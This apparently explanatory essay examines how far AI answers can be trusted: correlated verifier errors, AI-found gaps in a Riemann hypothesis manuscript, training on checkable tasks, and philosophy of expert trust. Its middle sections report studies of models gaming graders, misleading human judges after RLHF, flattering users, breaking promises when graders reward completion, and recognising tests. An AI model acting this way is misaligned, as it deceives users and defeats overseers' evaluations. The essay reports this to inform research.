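Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong. Each verifier passes 20% of wrong answers and 95% of right ones, and the user accepts only answers that pass every verifier:

| Verifiers | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 760 | 5.0% |
| Two, with independent errors | 8 | 722 | 1.1% |
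| Two, where the second passes 70% of the wrong answers that the first passes | 28 | 722 | 3.7% |
| Two that always agree | 40 | 760 | 5.0% |

If the two verifiers' errors are independent, adding the second removes 32 more wrong answers and rejects 38 more right ones. If they share most of their errors on wrong answers, it still rejects 38 more right answers but removes only 12 more wrong ones. If every available model accepts the same 10% of wrong answers, at least 20 of the 200 wrong answers will pass however many models check them.

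Shared mistakes also distort accuracy estimates based on agreement. Suppose A, B and C are each right 80% of the time, but A and B always make the same mistakes. A and B agree on everything, and each agrees with C 68% of the time. The calculation above would put the accuracy of A and B at 100% and that of C at only 68%, so the system would ignore the one verifier that could catch A and B's errors.

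Different models share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

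A second check is therefore worth more if it works differently from the first. Running the code, opening the cited article or asking a specialist can catch a mistake that every language model makes. For the treaty, looking up the text would settle the date, while five more models might all give the same wrong date.

Ma doubts that better AI verifiers will be enough for science, because paper mills can keep using cheap, unreliable models and every paper they produce still needs checking. Ma also cites benchmarks in which AI missed many of the significant errors in manuscripts. The first objection holds however good verifiers become, although a cheap and accurate one would make it matter less. The second applies to the particular models tested, and newer ones have found serious errors in very long texts.

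### The Masullo manuscript

On 20 November 2026, hours after Alpöge released the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo with a proposed proof of a more general version of the hypothesis. Masullo had worked on it for about 12 years without AI. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) wrote that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been examining the draft closely for months and that it was "so far looking good". Vakil had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish it before it was posted.

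About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of different AI models. He said these would need to be resolved before mathematicians could accept the proof (IANS, 2026). Readers had pointed to a key calculation that might be wrong and an inference that didn't follow, according to 凤凰网's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026). Conrad has since said the manuscript is undergoing major revision.

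Many of the gaps were in plain sight, so they don't show that AI did in eight hours what an expert couldn't do in months. APPSO (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, found a heading on page 514 of the draft followed only by a footnote that reads "Include section." The chapter that was supposed to derive the final result is two pages long and doesn't state its main theorem, and 17 references are just question marks. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo knew the draft contained many errors and that, by his own account, it was far from ready. Conrad may also have known about some of the gaps, since he was giving feedback on a draft that Masullo was still revising.

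The case is better evidence that finding an error takes less work than certifying that there is none. Once somebody reports a missing theorem on a particular page, a mathematician can check whether the report is right without reading the other 939 pages. One serious gap shows that the written argument is incomplete, although Masullo may be able to repair it.

If the AI models had found no errors, the proof would still have been unverified. If half of such drafts contain a serious error and an AI reading catches 90% of those, about 9% of the drafts that pass still contain one. To certify the proof, somebody would have to check every step or translate all of it into Lean. Alpöge's proof was far longer, but other people could certify it within a day because it was already in Lean.

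AI can also find errors in papers that have already passed peer review. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used it to check a few dozen published mathematics papers. It flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real. One was in the proof of a theorem in his own 2023 paper, in a section he had long wondered about. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A tool whose flags were right only 55% of the time would get all five right about once in twenty tries. The result also doesn't show whether the AI missed errors in the other papers.

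When readers are rewarded for finding errors, someone still has to check their reports. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has for decades paid $2.56 to the first reader to find an error in some of his books. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #7* (2026) reports that he has put off examining anything submitted after 25 November, because readers using language models were sending reports faster than he could check them. He sampled the recent reports and judged that most described mistakes other readers had already found. This would be expected if many readers use similar models, which tend to notice and miss the same errors. Knuth plans to publish updated lists of known errors before he looks at the new reports, which would let readers check for duplicates themselves.

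## Does training on checkable tasks make other answers reliable?

Developers use automatic checks to train models as well as to filter their answers. If a program can score an answer in seconds, a model can practise on millions of problems without anyone reading its attempts. This is one reason models have improved quickly at mathematics and code. But programs can't score most claims about history, medicine or strategy, so how reliable models are on these subjects depends partly on whether training on checkable tasks also improves their other answers.

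### How a check trains a model

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task, receives a score and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. To train a model to write sorting functions, one round might go like this:

1. The model writes eight versions of the function.
2. A program tests each version and gives it 1 point if it passes and 0 if it fails. Suppose two pass, so the average is 0.25.
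3. The training software subtracts the average from each score. Versions that passed now have 0.75, and versions that failed have −0.25.
4. The software adjusts the billions of numbers that determine the model's output, making the tokens in the passing versions more likely and those in the failing versions less likely.

The model learns to sort from its scores, without being shown how. If all eight versions pass, or all eight fail, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing from that round. Developers therefore look for problems that the model solves only some of the time.

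### The verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a blog post from July 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He gave five conditions that make a task easy to train on, and expected AI to solve every solvable problem that meets them within a few years:

| Condition | Sorting function | Ten-year plan for a hospital |
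|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | No, since managers, doctors and patients want different things |
| Checking a solution takes seconds | Yes | No, it takes ten years |
| Many solutions can go through the check at once | Yes, on more processors | No, the hospital can follow only one plan |
| The verdict closely tracks quality | Yes, if the tests are good | No, a poor plan may get lucky |
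| It is easy to rank solutions | Partly, by speed or by the share of tests passed | Only roughly |

Wei adds that people can make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a set of tests in advance. This is especially worthwhile for training, which reuses the same check many times. If a programmer spends ten hours writing tests at $60 an hour and the model makes a million attempts, the tests cost 0.06 cents per attempt.

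### Has progress followed the law?

Progress in mathematics and code fits the law well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI ability and found that progress had sped up on three, which mainly cover those two fields. Developers train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, heavily with reinforcement learning. These models improved two to three times as fast as other models.

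Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, WeirdML, even though this benchmark automatically scores programs written by AI models. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained models for its conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. WeirdML also had only about a year of earlier data, so the analysis could have missed a change.

Another easily checked task comes from Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). Staff photographed the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. Anyone with the answers can grade the responses at a glance, but the best models scored only about 40%. Developers can train models on a task like this because it is easy to check, but they still have to do that training.

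There is much less evidence about fields that people score by judgement, partly because researchers have been slow to build benchmarks for work that is hard to grade. The table combines results from earlier sections with figures from VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts*:

| Task | What decides the score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | Tests | From 60% to nearly 100% in a year |
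| Completing tasks on websites (WebArena) | A program | From 15% in 2023 to 74.3% in early 2026 |
| Writing patches that maintainers would merge | Maintainers' judgement | 24 points below the test scores, with weak evidence of slower growth |
| Answering questions on Chinese history (ProHist-Bench) | Historians' criteria | 28% for the best model, with no earlier score for comparison |
| Forecasting (Metaculus) | Events | From far behind professionals to level with them in just over a year |

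Developers can check a model's forecasts quickly during training by using past questions whose outcomes they already know, even though the outcomes of new forecasts can take months to appear. This fits Wei's point about preparation.

Models also make some progress on work that can't be checked easily. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes asking 12 models, released over three years, to reproduce the same piece of research. The models made steady partial progress, which would have been hidden if each attempt had been rated only as useful or useless. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that an automatic check would have had nothing to grade. This was only one task, but it suggests that AI can seem to have no effect on a field for years while models are getting better at the work.

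Wei's prediction is hard to refute because it covers only tasks that are possible to solve. If models fail at an easily checked task, the task may be impossible, or developers may need more time. The prediction would look doubtful if years of heavy training brought little progress on an easily checked task that people can do, or if models improved just as fast on tasks that nobody can check easily. Neither has clearly happened. However, AI companies have concentrated on mathematics and code, so progress there would probably have been faster even if ease of checking made no difference.

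### The errors that survive training

Training favours whatever passes the check, including wrong answers that the check misses. Suppose a check catches 90% of a model's errors, and training removes the answers that fail while keeping the others in the same proportions:

| Type of answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 93.75% |
| Wrong, and the check catches it | 36% | 0% |
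| Wrong, and the check misses it | 4% | 6.25% |

The model's error rate has fallen from 40% to about 6%, but the check now catches none of the remaining errors. A user who believed it still caught 90% of them would expect fewer than 1% of passed answers to be wrong.

On harder tasks, most of the answers that pass the check can be wrong. If 1% of the model's answers are right before training and another 4% are wrong but pass, training produces a model whose answers all pass but are wrong 80% of the time. Developers can discover this only with a different check, such as a larger set of tests or a specialist who reads a sample.

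The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives examples of outputs that weak checks reward, including wrong answers in the correct format, long reasoning that looks impressive but computes nothing, and invalid derivations in which every step looks plausible.

### When people do the scoring

Developers also train models on human approval. Since people can't read millions of answers, developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its predictions as the score.

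Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether such training makes wrong answers harder to spot. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one specific to the task and one based on general preferences. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and its reward depended only on the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this weak check because people in a pilot study typically wrote two or three simple tests.

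They then recruited 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each:

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
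| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the accuracy of the outputs. People spent about as long on the trained model's outputs as on the original's, so they hadn't become careless. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, and its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious problems with the experiment, described in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They report that the software had cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never saw the passages, so it could judge an argument only by whether it sounded right. When they fixed these problems and used a newer model, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

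Chandna and colleagues reran only that one setting and didn't repeat the study with people. They accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues' figures are a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people. Together, the two experiments suggest that whether models learn to be accurate or persuasive depends on whether the score can reflect the truth.

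Training on approval has also caused problems in a released product. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model extremely flattering. When a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, the model replied that this was "incredibly powerful".

### Models that learn about their graders

Newer models sometimes reason about what a grader will reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from cheating. For example, a model that expects a grader to notice might decide not to write code that merely fools the tests. It then does what its developers intended, but might not if it thought nobody would check.

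Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during its reinforcement learning. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described graders that reward completing the task, and the other's described graders that reward honesty. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor:

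| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when graders reward completion | Broke it when graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Late in training, whether the model kept its promise depended mostly on what it believed graders rewarded. These versions had received no safety training, so the released o3 may have behaved differently. But the result shows how a model can do well on an honesty test without being reliably honest. Højmark and colleagues also found that models sometimes recognised such tests and chose the answer they thought the evaluators wanted.

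Paul Christiano, who argued against Wentworth that people can often recognise bad work, gave a series of lectures on AI risk in Toronto in November 2026. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, he and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton worried there that training gives models an incentive to get high scores rather than to help people, and that models are learning to game the scoring. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes Christiano as saying that AI systems "can become aware that they are being tested" and reports his claim that they already adjust to what they think the evaluator is looking for.

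Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. But he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of controlling AI that far exceeds human abilities.

### Why grading can reward guessing

A check can be perfectly accurate and still encourage false claims. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models make things up partly because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has a 20% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.2 points on average, while answering "I don't know" scores nothing.

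Kalai and colleagues recommend changing how the main benchmarks are scored instead of adding new tests for made-up answers. One way is to deduct *k* points for a wrong answer. A model that has probability *p* of being right then gains by answering only if

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

With a one-point penalty, guessing pays only above 50% confidence, and with a three-point penalty, only above 75%.

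In an article about the paper, OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its small models. On a test of factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined the rest. A ranking by right answers alone puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same criticism of eight well-known benchmarks, including GPQA and SWE-bench. It also identifies a cause that changing how benchmarks are scored wouldn't remove. The people whose preferences train reward models often favour confident, fluent answers over hedged ones, so a model can earn a higher reward by sounding sure.

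The best penalty for a wrong answer also depends on how hard the answer is to check. A guess at the factors of a large number is useful even if it is right only 1% of the time, because one multiplication is enough to check it. A wrong guess about a drug's long-term effects can do harm because nobody can quickly find out that it is wrong. A developer can penalise wrong answers only where somebody knows which answers are wrong. For other questions, the model has to apply what it learned about admitting uncertainty on questions with known answers.

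### Scoring answers with a rubric

Developers can extend training to open-ended answers by writing a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. For advice about a sore throat, a rubric might give 5 points for asking about a penicillin allergy and 5 for explaining when to seek urgent care, and deduct 8 for recommending antibiotics without a reason. A language model checks the answer against each criterion, and the total score is the reward. HealthBench tests models in the same way, using criteria written by physicians.

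Such training depends on a reliable grader, and AI graders have improved. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes one for tasks that AI agents carry out on a computer. It agreed with people as often as people agreed with each other, and it almost never passed a failed attempt. One earlier grader passed at least 22% of failed attempts, and another passed at least 45%. Most of the improvement came from the grader's design rather than a better model.

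AI can also write the checks, and *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that does this for tasks that have none. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, the generated checks erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions, whereas the official checks more often accepted wrong ones. Accepting wrong solutions is usually worse for training because it reinforces errors, but a check that always rejects one sound method will teach the model to avoid that method. The system's developers haven't yet used its checks to train a model.

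Both projects concern tasks with a fairly definite result, such as whether an agent changed the right setting, so they are weaker evidence about grading a medical opinion or a historical argument. If 70% of specialists prefer one answer and 30% another, a fixed check can agree with at most 70% of them. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves more generally that no fixed check can be perfectly accurate where people disagree about the right answer.

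If the people who write a rubric share a false belief, training on the rubric also makes the model repeat that belief more consistently. Before the CAST trial, for example, many cardiologists wrongly believed that flecainide reduced deaths after heart attacks.

### Does reliability carry over?

The optimistic view is that training on mathematics and code teaches general habits, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking each step and trying another approach when one fails. These habits should also help with a legal argument or a diagnosis. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which even random rewards improved a model's mathematics. The researchers concluded that training had brought out ways of reasoning that the model had already learned from text. If so, training may bring them out in other subjects too.

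There is some evidence from mathematics that training on checkable tasks improves other answers. Official judges at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded a Google DeepMind model's written proofs by the same criteria as human contestants' proofs and gave it 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Proofs in ordinary prose are much harder to grade automatically than numerical answers. But developers may also have trained their models on graded proofs, so the result doesn't show how much training on answers that a program can check contributed.

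Reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned, such as the treaty date described earlier. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that having models check answers helped more with mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than with tasks where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 made up answers to 33% of questions in a test about people, compared with 16% for the earlier o1. o3 also got more questions right, because it made more claims overall.

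Calibration doesn't automatically improve either. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the claims it gives an 80% chance are right 80% of the time. OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated after it had learned to predict text, but much less so after the later training that made it a useful assistant. Developers can reward calibration directly with the Brier score on questions with known outcomes. That may be one reason why AI forecasters have improved, but that improvement doesn't show how well calibrated the same models are on claims that nobody will ever settle.

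Cheating learned on checkable tasks can also affect a model's other behaviour. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks then misbehaved in unrelated situations. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom found some of the same effect outside Anthropic's own training systems. In *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues from his own use of recent models that the part of a model that apologises and promises to obey doesn't control the part that writes code. This is an opinion rather than a measurement, but it is a reason not to assume that a model which is honest in conversation will also be honest in its work.

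The evidence suggests that training on checkable tasks improves a model's ability on other tasks more than its reliability. Models have become better at many tasks that no program can score, but their factual accuracy, calibration and honesty haven't consistently improved along with their mathematics. Most of the evidence is indirect, because developers train each new model on many things at once. A better test would be to train one copy of a model only on mathematics and code, leave another copy unchanged, and have specialists grade both copies' answers on law, medicine and history without knowing which copy wrote each answer.

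## When is it reasonable to rely on a claim nobody has checked?

People rely on unchecked claims all the time. A pharmacist doesn't weigh the powder in a 500 mg capsule, and a passenger doesn't inspect the plane's engines. The philosopher Hardwig begins *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) with a list of things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could look into any one of them, but he doesn't have time to look into them all.

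Suppose a doctor has evidence that a drug is safe and a patient has none. The patient may still have good reason to think that the doctor, or somebody the doctor relies on, has studied the question properly. Hardwig argues that this makes it rational for the patient to believe the drug is safe, even if the patient could never follow the evidence. Otherwise, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society discovered more, because nobody can master all of its discoveries.

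Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data for it. The team then split into five groups to analyse the data, and found 47 events of the right kind in more than two million pictures. Many of the authors wouldn't know how their colleagues had arrived at a particular number. If people could rationally believe only what they had checked themselves, even the authors couldn't rationally believe their own result.

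Hardwig accepts that a layperson can refuse to defer to an expert who is lying, has an interest in the answer or is covering for colleagues. He also requires the chain of people relying on other people to end with somebody who has the evidence. When a language model repeats the result of a clinical trial, the chain ends with the people who ran the trial. A result the model made up has nobody with evidence behind it, but it can look the same.

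*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that language models can't form or revise beliefs, so treating one as an expert is a mistake. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, think a system can give justified answers without understanding truth, as long as its answers reliably track it. People reasonably rely on thermometers, which have no beliefs, because there is evidence that thermometers work. A user needs similar evidence about a model.

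### Evidence about the source

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objects that Hardwig makes trust in experts sound blind. Someone who can't judge two experts' reasons can still gather evidence about the experts themselves. He lists five sources of this evidence: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals such as credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

A layperson often can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while another can't. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of expertise because people can learn to give them without it. Language models can produce unlimited arguments and give quick, smooth replies on every subject. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves, under stated assumptions, that a supervisor who sees only a model's text and can do only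 limited checking can't verify whether the model is being honest about what it knows. Signals from inside the computation, such as how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens, can reveal more, but most users never see them.

Agreement between sources adds evidence only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose an expert accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If she accepts a claim that had a 50% chance of being true, its probability rises to 80%. If an equally accurate, independent expert also accepts it, the probability rises to 94%. But even a thousand followers who each repeat the first expert's opinion 90% of the time, whether she is right or wrong, add no evidence. Because language models share many mistakes, agreement between five of them is much weaker evidence than agreement between five independent experts.

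Benchmark scores and evaluators' reports serve as a model's credentials, but they may reveal less than a person's credentials do. Goedecke (2026) explains in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise* that outsiders can't judge a mathematician's ideas, so they judge by the famous problems the mathematician has solved. This worked because solving such problems usually required good new ideas. AI may be able to solve them without such ideas, although Goedecke isn't sure that current models lack them.

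A source's interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research in which 38% of reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An AI developer profits when users like and trust its model's answers, though the model itself isn't paid for them.

Goldman considers track records perhaps the best source of evidence about whether to trust an expert, because many claims that only an expert can judge today will be easy for anyone to judge later. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. A forecaster who is repeatedly right about such things must have special knowledge or a special method. A developer can build a model's track record quickly by asking it thousands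 of questions with known answers, but the record covers only that version of the model and those kinds of question.

### Treating the model as an instrument

Physicists also have to decide whether to believe a new instrument when they can't see what it is measuring in any other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) sets out the philosopher Allan Franklin's strategies for telling a real result from an artifact, which is an effect that the instrument or the experiment itself produces. It combines them with two from the philosopher Ian Hacking, intervention and independent confirmation. The pharmacist could apply several of them to the forecast that the hospital will use 20% more amoxicillin this winter:

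| Strategy | Example from physics or biology | What the pharmacist could do | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrate on known cases | Check that a new spectrometer shows the known lines of hydrogen | Ask the model to "forecast" ten past winters, each from the hospital's earlier records | An hour or two |
| Reproduce a known artifact | Look for the spectrum of the oil that holds the sample | Include a month that a clerk counted twice, and see whether the model's trend shows a jump | Minutes |
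| Intervene | Inject fluid into a cell and see whether it changes shape under the microscope | Double the flu cases in the request and see whether the forecast rises | Cents |
| Use an independent method | Look at the same cell with a different kind of microscope | Compare the forecast with average growth in past years | Minutes |
| Rule out other explanations | Show that signals from Saturn's rings weren't due to lightning, dust or faulty transmission | List every way the model could have gone wrong | No clear limit |
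| Rely on a well-tested theory of the instrument | Use the physics behind the electron microscope | Nothing, because no theory predicts which of a model's answers are right | Not available |

The first four checks remain practical because none requires knowing what will happen this winter. They are better at exposing a bad forecast than at confirming a good one. If doubling the flu cases leaves the forecast unchanged, the model probably isn't using them. If the forecast rises, it may still rise by the wrong amount. A model that gets one winter in five wrong still has an 11% chance of getting ten in a row right.

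Another of Franklin's strategies, treating a coherent pattern in the results as evidence that they are real, works badly for language models. Galileo's early telescope might have produced false spots of light, but it was very unlikely to produce spots that moved like moons around Jupiter, so their motion was evidence that the moons were real. A language model can easily produce a coherent but false account, because it learned from text that is usually coherent.

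Statistical arguments also need to account for the number of attempts. Particle physicists used to announce a new particle if a bump in their graph had only a 0.27% probability of arising by chance. They lowered the threshold to 0.0064% after realising that they plotted enough graphs each year to make some chance bumps likely. A user who rewords a question until the model gives a welcome answer has the same problem. If each wording independently has a 5% chance of producing that answer by luck, twenty wordings have a 64% chance of producing it at least once.

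The sociologist Harry Collins argued that testing an instrument can be circular. Physicists know that a detector works if it gives the right result, but they may need a working detector to find out what the right result is. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin replies that Collins's main example, an early search for gravity waves, wasn't typical. Physicists usually calibrate with a substitute signal, and there is seldom much doubt that it resembles the real one closely enough. There is often much more doubt when a language model is tested on questions with known answers, because they may be poor substitutes for questions whose answers nobody knows.

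### When nobody can follow the steps

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to anyone who doesn't know every step that affects whether its result is justified. It is essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible to know them all. A large computer simulation is essentially opaque because nobody could live long enough to go through its steps, and the same is true of the computation that produces a language model's reply.

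Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that scientists can still be justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. This view, computational reliabilism, adapts an older theory of Goldman's. In Goldman's example, a good espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next one will be good, but a good espresso that a bad machine makes by luck does not.

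Scientists also need reasons to think the simulation is reliable, and Durán and Formanek give four sources of them:

- verification and validation, which test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match measurements;
- robustness analysis, which tests whether models built in different ways agree;
- the record of past successes and failures;
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own.

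A language model can have a track record, and people can compare its answers with known facts. But it has no equations that correctly describe medicine or history, so the verification half of verification and validation has nothing to test.

One objection to computational reliabilism is that the methods for establishing reliability must themselves be reliable. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain ends. It is also unclear which track record to judge an answer by. If a model is right on 95% of questions about medicines but 60% of questions about rare side effects, an answer about a rare side effect belongs to both groups. The narrower group is usually the better guide, but it may contain too few checked answers to give a useful estimate of accuracy.

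Reliability may also not be enough when an error would seriously harm someone. A program that names the right suspect 999 times in 1,000 is reliable, but the person it wrongly names in the remaining case may go to prison for somebody else's crime. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that reliability can't morally justify such uses, and that people need to build safeguards around the program's output.

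### "It was right on the claims I checked"

Most users have a simpler reason for trusting a model: it was right whenever they checked, so it is probably right this time. This is good reasoning if three things are true:

1. The new claim is the same kind of task as the checked ones.
2. The checked claims were a random sample of that kind.
3. Nobody selected or trained the model to pass those particular checks.

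Suppose a pharmacist asks a model to copy 5,000 doses from a formulary into a spreadsheet, then checks 300 at random and finds no errors. The tasks are alike and the model had no information about which rows the pharmacist would check, so the pharmacist can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the doses are wrong. That makes it reasonable to rely on an unchecked row. But if one row gives a baby ten times the usual dose, the pharmacist should check it, because an odd-looking row is much more likely than an average row to be wrong.

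*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) describes a case where the inference fails. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a program on about 1,850 identity photos to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they assigned the labels at random and trained it again, its accuracy fell to 48%. This suggests that the program had found a real difference between the two original sets of photos, but it doesn't show that the difference had anything to do with crime. Durán argues that nobody is justified in believing that a person is a criminal because of their face, however accurately the program sorts photos.

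The program's score came from sorting a collection of photos, about 40% of which showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by police. Judging strangers is a different task. Suppose 1% of passers-by have a conviction, and the program flags 90% of that group and 10% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 passers-by, it would flag 108, and 99 of those would have no conviction.

The second premise is a problem for claims that nobody can check, because they can never be in the sample. Suppose a model makes 100 claims and the user can check 60. If 2% of the checkable claims and 20% of the other 40 are wrong, checking all 60 would turn up about one mistake. The user might then expect about one mistake among the other 40, when there are eight. The third premise often fails too, since training can remove the errors that checks catch and leave the others.

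Waiting can help with forecasts, because they can be checked later and added to the AI's track record. It doesn't help with claims about what would have happened under different circumstances. To rely on those, the user has to argue that the unchecked tasks are similar to the checked ones, and a high score on the checked tasks can't establish that.

### Do higher stakes demand more evidence?

Suppose a model says that a medicine contains no penicillin, and such answers are right 99% of the time. A pharmacist can rely on that answer when arranging shelves, but should read the packet before giving the medicine to a patient with a severe penicillin allergy.

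Philosophers disagree about why. Jason Stanley, and separately Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, argued that stakes affect what a person knows or is justified in believing. On this view, the first pharmacist may know that the medicine contains no penicillin while the second, with the same evidence, doesn't. In a related argument from 1953, Richard Rudner held that scientists need more evidence to accept that a drug isn't toxic than to accept that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective, because a mistake about the drug would be worse.

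Critics reply that evidence determines how likely a claim is, and stakes determine only what to do about it. It would be strange if learning something about a patient made the pharmacist stop knowing what was in a medicine. Richard Jeffrey answered Rudner in 1956 that scientists can't foresee every use of their results, so they should report probabilities and let others decide what to do.

Both sides would tell the second pharmacist to read the packet, and the decision rule for checks accounts for the size of the loss. The dispute matters more when people pass claims on. If the first pharmacist enters "no penicillin" in the hospital's database, somebody may later rely on that entry to treat a patient with a penicillin allergy. Jeffrey's advice is safer in this case, because a reader who sees "AI answer, not compared with the packet" would know to check the packet.

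### Checking moves trust somewhere else

Even with a check as strict as Lean's, a reader still has to take something on trust. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He describes deductive reasoning as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who gives in only when the argument forces them to. Lean automates the sceptic's role, but a reader who sees only that Lean accepted a proof hasn't been through the dialogue. Friedman therefore says that he won't know OpenAI's October results are true until he has studied them himself.

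DeMillo and Lipton are more hostile in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). Nearly fifty years after arguing that proofs become reliable through a social process, they call the October release "industrial pollution" and argue that automated checking leads to a regress, because people still need a reason to trust the program that checks the proof.

Friedman is right that people still have to trust something, but it matters what they have to trust. Without Lean, somebody who believed the Riemann proof would have been trusting Alpöge and Claude to make no mistake in an argument too long for anyone to read. After the check, they were trusting a short statement that experts had vetted and several independent checkers that people had tried hard to break. Those are much better things to trust, so the check was worthwhile even though it didn't provide certainty.

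Human proofs never provided certainty either. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) calls the absolute certainty of published proofs a "convenient lie", because mathematicians don't write out every formal step. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) values mathematics above all for its consistency and its reliability in support of science. Every step of a formal proof is checked, down to the foundations.

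If knowing a result required studying all of it, the 99 physicists wouldn't know their own result. Friedman's standard is a better test of whether somebody understands a theorem than of whether they may rely on it. Other checks also shift trust from one source to another. For example, a pharmacist who looks up a dose is trusting the formulary's editors instead of the model.

### Relying on a claim without verifying it

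The pharmacist has to place an order before anyone can check the forecast. Suppose 20% more amoxicillin means 2,000 extra packs. If the hospital buys them and doesn't need them, it loses $2 a pack, or $4,000. If it needs them and hasn't bought them, emergency supplies cost an extra $10 a pack, or $20,000.

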